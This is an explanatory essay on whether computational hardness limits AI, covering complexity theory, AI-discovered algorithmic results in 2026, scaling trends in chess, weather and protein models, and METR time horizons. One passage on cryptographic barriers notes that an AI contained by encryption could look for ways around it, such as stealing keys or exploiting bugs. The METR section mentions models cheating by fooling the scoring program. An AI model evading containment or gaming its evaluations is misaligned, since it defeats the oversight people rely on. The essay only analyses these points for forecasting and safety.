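The first two premises are the weakest. Hardness results apply to methods that must give exact answers on every input, and real tasks seldom require that. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, yet Gwern notes that programs have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Logistics companies use such methods every day to plan deliveries.

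Naam also cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult. AlphaFold avoided this difficulty by learning from natural proteins. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not the worst cases that theorists can construct.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a hard problem easier. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about approximation. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique gives. This result also concerns the worst case, so a program can still do better on ordinary inputs.

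The benefit of more computing power depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows how much larger a problem someone can solve in the same time with more compute.

| Work needed for size N | With 1,000 times the compute | With 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| N² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
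| N³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| 2ᴺ | 10 units larger | 20 units larger |

Gwern argues that a powerful agent can overcome steep growth by using thousands or millions of times more resources. This works for problems that take N² or N³ steps, so the third premise fails for them. But if a problem requires 2ᴺ steps, a million times more compute only raises the largest solvable size from, say, 60 variables to 80. The third premise holds for such problems, and the solver needs a better method or an easier version of the problem.

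The fourth and fifth premises fail when agents compete or work through long chains of steps. A player who wins 55% of games wins a 101-game match about 84% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it does so 90% of the time. In Gwern's more lopsided example, a 2016 chess program expected to beat Magnus Carlsen in 94% of games would win 99.8% of five-game matches against him.

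Theorists have proved that perfect chess play on an N × N board takes exponential time in the worst case. This bound applies to people and machines alike, but it didn't keep human champions ahead of computers on the ordinary board, because beating them didn't require perfect play.

### Where hardness does protect something

The investment firm Pebblebed takes the opposite view in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. The essay argues that complexity theory classifies problems by the best possible solution, so its limits hold for any mind, however clever. It recommends using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to build codes.

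Cryptography avoids most of Gwern's objections. Cryptographers choose keys at random and rely on problems that they believe are hard on typical inputs, not just on rare ones. An almost correct key is useless, so approximation doesn't help. Lengthening a key adds very little work for the defender. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and each extra bit would double that time.

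Few other tasks have all these features, which makes cryptography a poor model for the limits of AI in general. Attackers also rarely need to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists methods from leaked US National Security Agency documents, which include stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and intercepting hardware in the post. An AI contained by unbreakable encryption could look for similar ways around it.

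The security of cryptographic codes rests on conjecture. Pebblebed's 2025 essay says that serious people are mostly not worried about AI breaking cryptography. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that some of the algorithms AI discovers will break systems now in use. He was virtually certain that AI labs already had unpublished results in that area, though much less sure what they were. So a forecaster should put less trust in any particular code than in the general claim that some codes are hard to break.

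### AI can change which problems count as hard

A quantum computer runs known algorithms on new hardware, so the list of its uses has stayed stable. AI runs on ordinary chips and can't perform a quantum computer's operations, but it can search for new algorithms. It can therefore find easier ways to solve problems that people believed, but had not proved, to be hard.

The clearest case is the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. The hypothesis, which researchers had assumed since 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose worst-case running time grows more slowly than that, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with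 its own. Other researchers soon posted simpler versions, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an even more elementary one by late November.

Theorists had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that was disproved with it, to argue that many other problems have no faster methods. One is computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. Those arguments have now lost their support, but that does not in itself provide a faster method for edit distance.

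The practical gain so far is zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. The input needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). No such input could exist, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The figure applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, not to the simpler versions or later ones, but it shows that a better growth rate can make no practical difference.

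Companies use linear programming to choose the quantities, such as how much of each product to make, that give the best result within a set of limits. The possible choices form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best one lies at a corner. The simplex method, the classic way to find it, moves along the edges from corner to corner.

Two questions about linear programming had been open for decades:

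- **How long can the walk be?** The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a route with polynomially many edges connects any two corners. Gil Kalai, a mathematician, ran an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it and failed.
- **Do long numbers have to add steps?** Known polynomial methods needed more arithmetic steps when the input numbers had more digits. A "strongly polynomial" method would not. Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, still described this as unsolved in February.

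OpenAI answered both on 24 November. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports that the conjecture is false, that a strongly polynomial algorithm exists, and that a class of games of chance has a new polynomial method. The first result means that a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't be polynomial in the worst case, but the second shows that linear programming as a whole is easier than anyone had proved.

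Neither answer means that a company's planning software will run faster. The optimisation researcher Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. According to an AI model Huiberts consulted, the smallest solid in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. More importantly, real programs slightly shift the limits of a problem before solving it, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

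For some other new algorithms, the maximum speed-up is easy to work out. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a method, found largely by GPT-6.2 Astra, for linking all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. It removes a factor from the running time that researchers had failed to remove for decades. That factor is at most about 4 for any network that could exist, so removing it gives only a small speed-up in practice, and possibly none if the new method's individual steps are slower.

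### P versus NP

As of 3 December 2026, no one had proved whether P equals NP. Nearly all experts believe that they are different, partly because so many people have failed to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Computational Complexity, reprints a text from about two years earlier. According to that text, a more convincing reason is that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP easy, and no comparable result supports the conjectured limits on two easier problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all points on a map. Belief in those limits rested more heavily on failed attempts, which are weaker evidence now that AI systems are trying too.

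In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in several strong assumptions, including the strong exponential time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI has disproved the hypothesis and proved the conjecture.

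Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis failed, then rose to 96% after the proof about the permanent. The small changes make sense because the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, which is compatible with P ≠ NP. The proof about the permanent concerns an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that theorists had regarded as an easier first step since the 1970s.

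The experts disagree much more about when a proof will come. Aaronson wrote that he feels, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He had not expected lower bounds of the kind OpenAI proved for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. One reader replied that mathematicians eventually proved which way of stacking spheres is densest, although that proof also had to rule out every denser arrangement.

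Aaronson's view fits the events of 2026 better, since AI has just proved several lower bounds that seemed too hard to prove. But Fortnow's point about missing methods would also explain why the labs have not yet solved this problem, though they have solved many others.

Whether P = NP may matter less for forecasting what AI will speed up than the question's fame suggests. Programmers already assume that P ≠ NP, so a proof of it would not make any program slower or faster. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems could still be too slow to use. Only a practical algorithm would transform research, and almost nobody expects one.

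### No free lunch

People also cite the "no free lunch" theorems against general intelligence. These theorems concern search and learning, not running time. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

For example, suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary string and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 such strings, and for each three-digit opening, one continues with 0 and one with 1. Any rule, however sophisticated, is therefore right on exactly 8 of the 16. A rule that continues obvious patterns gets 0000 right but 0001 wrong.

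The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, but most of those problems hardly ever arise. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of 20 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them have a description of 1,000 bits or less, so nearly all of them are long tables with no short rule behind them. Scientists study a world in which nearby things affect each other most, small changes usually have small effects and the same laws apply everywhere. A learner suited to such a world can outperform other learners on almost every problem it meets and do worse on patternless tables that it is very unlikely to meet.

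The theorems do apply to data without structure. No amount of intelligence will predict a fair lottery from past draws.

### Can AI learn every pattern in nature?

Demis Hassabis has conjectured that nature's patterns have enough structure for AI on ordinary computers to learn them. *Can AI "Beat" Quantum Computing?* (2024), on the blog rdvlivefromtokyo, summarises remarks he made at a Google DeepMind event that year. He thought that all the important real-world problems could be solved on classical computers, by doing the heavy computation in advance to build a model that then guides the search. The blog's author found the idea interesting but pointed out that some problems can only be solved exactly, and that quantum computers have exponential advantages on some of them.

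AlphaFold supports the conjecture, but factoring large numbers appears to contradict it. Hassabis could reply that large numbers chosen to be hard to factor are a human invention, not a pattern in nature. The terms "important" and "natural" are vague enough that he could dismiss many exceptions.

The quantum researcher Robbie King tests the conjecture more sharply in *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, published on Quantum Frontiers. He first excludes random samples like those from Google's Willow processor, because nobody can check them and so they give a scientist nothing to predict.

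Chemistry and materials are more promising for AI. Physicists often want to understand one molecule, or a material with a few adjustable properties, and the quantities they measure tend to vary smoothly, so a model can learn from some cases and predict the rest. King suggests the main obstacle may be a lack of accurate training data, which quantum computers could supply. He also argues that a single case can't be a computationally hard problem, since solving it takes a fixed amount of resources. That is true by definition, but the fixed amount can still be more than all the computers on Earth could provide.

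King sets three conditions for a pattern to resist classical AI even after training: a quantum computer can calculate it efficiently, a quantum experiment can verify it, and it is hard for classical computers to calculate for typical settings of the system, not just rare ones. It might then be impossible for any classical model of practical size to predict the pattern, however much data it was trained on. Google has produced one such signal on a quantum processor by measuring how disturbances spread through random circuits. Hassabis's conjecture matters most outside the laboratory, where it remains open because no one knows whether anything similar occurs there.

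### When the information is missing

Some predictions fail because nobody has measured the starting conditions well enough. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after:

Forecast time = T × log₂(E / e)

Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once its error is 100 times the starting error. The forecast lasts 2 × log₂(100) = 13.3 days. If the starting measurements are ten times as accurate, the error can grow 1,000-fold before the forecast becomes useless, so the forecast lasts 19.9 days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 6.6 days, so doubling the original forecast time requires measurements 100 times as accurate.

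The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. Errors in small features such as single storm clouds double within hours and then spread to larger features. Many meteorologists therefore think that day-by-day forecasts cannot extend beyond roughly two weeks, however good the data are.

AI can produce forecasts with less computation, and it can correct errors that come from a flawed model rather than flawed measurements. It can also design better instruments or work out where to place them. But it can't recover details that left no trace in the data.

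People can often get what they need without a precise forecast. Climate scientists predict average temperatures decades ahead without knowing the weather on any particular day. Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An engineer can keep a pole balanced on its end with small, frequent corrections, even though nobody could predict which way it would fall if left alone.

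## How much progress does more computing power buy in different fields?

More computing power improves results in many fields, but each equal step of progress usually takes more of it than the last. A chess program, for instance, has needed about ten times as much calculation for every 242 points added to its rating. A scaling trend is the measured relation between performance at a task and compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model or to run experiments. Unlike complexity theory, which mostly describes the hardest inputs a solver could meet, a scaling trend records the results people got from their compute on the problems they actually had.

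### Five fields over several decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and compute in five fields:

- **Chess:** programs from 1957 to 2019, rated by their games against people until 2006 and by the world computer championship after that. The measure of compute is positions examined per second.
- **Go:** games between programs and people since 1990, because hardly anyone recorded the compute of earlier programs.
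- **Weather:** temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency, whose computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.
- **Protein structure:** entries in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Of about 200 papers from the contest, only five gave enough detail to work out the compute.
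- **Oil:** BP's exploratory offshore wells. The study was meant to cover four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%.

For each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute:

Performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The slope b is the gain that goes with ten times more compute.

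| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the compute | Share of variation explained | Gain in a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.21 |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 |
| BP's drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 |

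Competitive chess uses Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, a program needs 4.13 tenfold increases, or about 13,500 times the compute, to gain 1,000 points. The compute used for chess grew by 38% a year on average, and at that rate a 13,500-fold increase takes about 30 years.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady gains need exponentially growing compute. In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million, so each extra move multiplies the work by ten. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times as much calculation. Forecasters also run the same model 50 to 100 times from slightly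 different starting conditions to see how much the results vary.

### How far to trust the slopes

Compute, time and better algorithms all increased together in these fields, and any two things that rise for fifty years will correlate. To deal with this, the study includes a stricter test, shown in the last column of the table, of whether a bigger jump in compute from one record to the next went with a bigger jump in performance. On this test, the chess gain shrinks to 93 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 1,000 points would take more than 50 billion times the compute instead of 13,500 times. Compute explains only 3% of the variation in chess, and weather forecasts more than three days ahead show no clear effect. The test may be too strict, since programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

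Thompson and colleagues cite engineering tests to support their claim that more compute caused the progress. For example, NOAA can let a forecast that has to finish in one hour run for two and see whether it improves. Such tests are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show how much of the past half-century's progress it caused. The history of chess suggests that better algorithms also caused much of the progress. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level, while the Deep Blue supercomputer of 1996 needed to examine 200 million positions a second. Yet the regression attributes only 12% of the variation to factors other than compute, because better programs and faster machines arrived together.

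For proteins, the study includes a test that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods by keeping the program fixed. The Rosetta@home project gave its existing software more computing time so that it could try more candidate shapes for each protein. According to the regression table, ten times the compute raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, depending on how hard the protein was. (The text beside the table gives gains ten times higher, apparently because of a misread scale.) If the table is right, compute alone accounted for roughly a tenth of the 6.7 points in the main result, and the rest came from better methods that also used more compute.

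The oil estimate is the least convincing. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, and the study estimates that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power had stayed the same. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which adds about 10 points a year at the estimated 43 points per tenfold increase. Together, these estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by about 4 points a year, or some 80 points over two decades, which is hard to believe. More likely, computing power and drilling difficulty rose so closely together that a regression on 33 data points could not separate their effects.

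### Ceilings and units

A straight-line trend also can't continue indefinitely. AlphaFold 2, the best protein entry in the data, scored 92 out of 100. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, about 16 times more compute would raise that to 100, the maximum. After nine more tenfold increases, the line for three-day weather forecasts reaches an error of zero, which is impossible.

The study also fits a power law, in which the forecast error falls by a fixed percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, instead of a fixed number of degrees, and never reaches zero. This curve fits the weather data almost as well. Under it, each tenfold increase cuts the three-day error by about 8%, so halving the error takes about 300 million times more compute. After nine more tenfold increases, the error would be about 1.4 degrees. Past data don't show which curve is right, so extending either one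 very far is unwise.

The choice of unit also affects whether returns look poor. Suppose two chess programs are evenly matched, and giving one of them ten times the compute puts it 242 Elo points ahead. It should then win about 80% of the game points, or four for every one its opponent wins. If another tenfold increase adds the same Elo gain, it should win about sixteen for every one. Each increase adds the same number of Elo points but quadruples the ratio of game points won. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so part of the "exponential compute for linear gains" in chess and Go comes from the way players measure skill.

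These gains can't be compared in value across fields, because there is no agreed way to convert Elo points into a third of a degree. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy and that an offshore well costs $650 million on average. Avoiding one dry well at that price could pay for a very large computer, so an oil company may sensibly buy more computing power even if the improvement in results would be too small to justify the expense in a business with less money at stake.

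### What AlphaFold 2 changed

The study can't show whether AlphaFold 2 beat the earlier trend, even though it looks like a sharp break from earlier progress. The trend line is fitted to only five points, and AlphaFold 2 is one of them, so the line will pass close to it. Another of the five is the first AlphaFold, whose compute was estimated indirectly from a similar program.

The big change was in the data. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, and it also draws on related proteins from other species, because positions that change together in evolution often touch in the folded protein. Its designers chose a network that passes information between every pair of positions. The program did not need to be large. According to *protein lms* (2026), a review of AI models for proteins, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 each have fewer than a billion parameters,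 the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Large language models have many times more.

AlphaFold 3 added predictions of how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. But a predicted shape leaves many biological questions unanswered. Some working proteins have no fixed shape, and the same review reports that AlphaFold 2 can't tell them from random sequences that aren't proteins. A predicted shape also doesn't show how well a protein will work after a mutation, which drug designers and geneticists often want to know.

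### Weather forecasts without the physics

AI models clearly broke the old relationship between computing power and accuracy in weather forecasting. A traditional forecast solves equations for the movement of air and heat, which takes a supercomputer every time. An AI weather model learns from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over the next few hours, then applies that step repeatedly. Training takes a lot of computing power, but afterwards a single graphics chip can often produce a forecast, orders of magnitude faster than the traditional method. A chart like NOAA's, with accuracy plotted against the power of the forecasting computer, would show accuracy rising while computing power falls.

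In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately plain model with 204 million parameters. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European weather centre, on 2020 weather and matched GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They estimate that training GraphCast took about 10²¹ calculations, over four weeks on 32 chips. Their model, which has a different architecture, reached the same accuracy with 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, about a seventeenth as many, in about six hours on 32 chips of the same generation.

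This was possible because both models could learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 that combines old measurements with a physics-based model. AI forecasts therefore still depend on traditional weather science for their training data, and they need measurements of today's weather to start from. AI forecasts also blur fine detail. If a storm could hit either of two places, a model minimizes its average error by predicting a weak storm in both. Subramanian and colleagues restored much of the detail, with little loss of accuracy, by changing the training goal near the end of training, but no training method removes the limits that chaos sets on long forecasts.

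### When a scaling trend runs out of data

Subramanian and colleagues also measured how their model improves with compute by training versions with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Over that thousandfold range of compute, the error in predicting the next six hours fell along a predictable curve, as long as they increased model size and training data together.

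They then used the curve to predict the results of two larger runs, with 5 and 37.5 times the largest compute budget so far, and carried out both. Both models did worse than predicted. ERA5 holds only about 350,000 hourly snapshots, so the smaller run went through the data about 6 times and the larger about 14. The larger model had begun to memorise past weather instead of learning how weather behaves. A standard remedy for memorisation narrowed the gap between its results on familiar and unfamiliar weather, but they were still worse than the curve predicted. This is a better test than most scaling studies contain, because the prediction came before the runs.

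Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, compared five existing AI weather models, spending more than 430,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Each model's squared error on six-hour forecasts followed a power law in the amount of data processed, counting repeats:

Error = α × D^(−β)

Here D is the amount of data, and a larger β means faster improvement. β ranged from 0.34 for a model called SFNO to 0.51 for one called Aurora. With ten times the data, Aurora's squared error falls by a factor of 3.2, so its typical error falls by a factor of about 1.8. SFNO's typical error falls by a factor of about 1.5.

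These slopes are far steeper than NOAA's 8% per tenfold increase in compute, but the comparison is loose because a model early in its training has a lot of room to improve and six hours ahead is easy to forecast. Two of the five models did well with a single layer of processing, which suggests that a nearly linear formula can predict six-hour changes. The ranking also depends on the weather variable. Aurora was best at wind and GraphCast at temperature near the ground. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) fits a separate curve for each variable and forecast length to account for such differences.

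Chemists and materials scientists use models to predict how atoms behave. Subramanian and colleagues point out that developers of these models already use fitted scaling trends to decide how large a model to train and how much data to train it on.

### Protein models that get worse as they grow

The clearest example of a flattening trend comes from protein language models, which learn from protein sequences alone, without data on the proteins' shapes. A common type is trained to predict hidden amino acids (the units in the chain) from the rest of the sequence. Larger models do better at this task. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the training error closely follows a power law and concludes that larger models should bring substantial gains.

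Biologists mostly use the models for other tasks, such as predicting fitness, meaning how well a protein works after a mutation. The standard test is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments in which researchers made many mutants of a protein and measured each one. *protein lms* reports that performance on this test levels off at about a billion parameters and declines beyond five billion, in several families of models. Even very simple methods that combine related sequences with the protein's shape do better than models with billions of parameters.

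Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why larger protein models can be worse at predicting the effects of mutations in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*. They tested six sizes of one model, ESM2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 experiments. The version with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. To score a mutation, researchers compare the probability that the model gives to the mutant with the probability it gives to the natural protein. A small model gives similar probabilities to all amino acids, so every mutation looks harmless. The largest model gives nearly all the probability to the natural amino acid at almost every position, so almost every mutation looks harmful. In both cases, the scores do little to separate harmful mutations from harmless ones.

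For example, about 20% of mutations in PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, are harmful. The version of ESM2 with 150 million parameters reproduced that split fairly well, and its predictions correlated at 0.55 with measured cell growth (1 would be a perfect ranking). The smallest and largest versions both had correlations below 0.3. Across all 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of around 0.3, and models of every size did about equally well at that level. So the problem with large models is overconfidence, which a different way of training or scoring might fix.

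There are signs that larger protein models can perform better. According to *protein lms*, the performance of the ProGen3 models often peaks at about 3 billion parameters, but usually keeps improving with size if the models are first tuned on the task. In *ProtLingo* (2026), larger conventional models generally had the best scores on tests that included ProteinGym, though the paper's own compact model did best for its size. But *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found no benefit from size in predicting how strongly antibodies bind, whether they clump together or how long they last in the body, and only marginal gains in predicting heat stability and the risk of an immune reaction.

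Too little data is also a problem for some biological models. *ProteomeLM* describes a model that learns from an organism's whole set of proteins. The model's error fell steadily as it grew from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but at 328 million it failed to improve and sometimes got worse. At that size, the model had more parameters than there were distinct proteins to learn from, and changing its shape didn't help.

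### More sequences or more experiments?

Adding data helps only if it is the right data. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compares 14 copies of one model, each trained on a public database of protein sequences as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Later copies were trained on far more sequences but were not reliably better at predicting protein fitness. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, while the database grew by a billion sequences. Even in the best year, the average correlation between predictions and experiments was only 0.38.

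Laboratory measurements helped much more. Adding a simple statistical model trained on 10% of the measured mutants raised the correlation to 0.52, and training it on 80% raised it to about 0.675. These figures overstate the benefit, because the training and test mutants often had changes at the same position in the protein, which makes the test easier. For β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, training on a single experiment did as well as about a decade of growth in the sequence database. This comparison also favors laboratory data, because the later experiments used for testing had measured nearly the same mutations.

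Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not yet reached the point where more data stops helping. The β-lactamase results support this, because the correlation for predictions made from sequences alone rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. For proteins in general, the ups and downs from year to year mainly show that it matters which sequences are added. Money for predicting the effects of mutations would probably be better spent on new experiments than on a larger computer.

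### The falling price of a given result

The slope measures how much more compute the next gain requires, but the price of compute determines when anyone can afford it. If prices stayed the same, the 13,500-fold increase in compute needed to gain 1,000 Elo points would cost 13,500 times as much. In the chess data, the compute a dollar buys grew by about 48% a year. At that rate, a lab with a fixed budget could afford the increase after about 24 years. If the price instead fell 13-fold every year, the lab could afford it in under four years with the same slope.

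The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, although it measures something slightly different. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

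How fast costs fall varies with the task and with time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of matching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the fall slows because companies can charge extra for a new ability only until rivals catch up. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

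To see what the difference means for a forecast, take a result that costs $1 million today and a laboratory that can spend $1,000. The price has to fall 1,000-fold:

Years to wait = log(1,000) / log(yearly fall in price)

The laboratory would wait 2.7 years at 13-fold growth a year, 4.5 years at 4.7-fold, and almost 18 years at the 48% a year from the chess data.

Cheaper attempts can also make up for an unreliable model when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts. A hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one solution. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 1,300 attempts, and success is almost certain. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The gain disappears if a person has to spend an hour checking each answer, because Epoch's figure covers only the price of producing answers.

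Epoch's rate combines cheaper chips, better software and competition between companies, so it can't be used as the price of raw calculation in the chess or weather trends. It also doesn't measure how fast the best models improve, because it tracks the cost of matching scores that some model has already reached. One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are subsidizing some of the fall in price. Subsidies could explain part of the 725-fold drop in 18 months, but it is too large to be mostly subsidy unless the companies now lose hundreds of times what they charge.

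Cheaper compute helps least where data limits progress. The ERA5 weather record, for example, grows by 8,760 hourly snapshots a year, or about 2.5%. Finer-grained records or simulated weather might supply more data, but cheaper compute alone would only let the largest weather models train on the same 350,000 snapshots more times.

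## At which tasks have general AI models improved fastest?

General AI models, which each handle many kinds of work, have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Progress has been slower, or at least harder to demonstrate, where only an expert can judge the work. Comparing such different tasks requires a common unit, which chess ratings and forecast errors don't provide. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to do the same task.

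### Measuring difficulty in human time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may take much less than two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

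METR estimates a time horizon in four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model makes six separate attempts at each task, with tools for writing and running code.
3. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating, such as work that fools the scoring program without doing the task.
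4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In one of the longer tasks, the model has to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, without changing what the tool does. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that this takes human programmers about eight hours.

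The fitted curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β is roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon then has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth as long, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

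The curve also doesn't show how much a model's success rate varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced employee for a day.

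### The comparison of July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and used a different method to estimate progress in driving.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
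| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured in another way | About 20 months |

Models had short horizons on computer use, but those horizons grew at a normal rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap takes a little under two years to close, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Part of the gap may have come from clumsy tools. OSWorld, a paper that introduced a test of computer use, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In driving, horizons were short and also grew slowly.

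METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. But many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated them, and it warned that individual results were noisy.

The time horizon measure also failed on some tests, because it is informative only if the tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Models correctly answered well over half the questions about hour-long videos, but video length hardly affected their scores. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

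### How long the horizons are now

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in METR's suite. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

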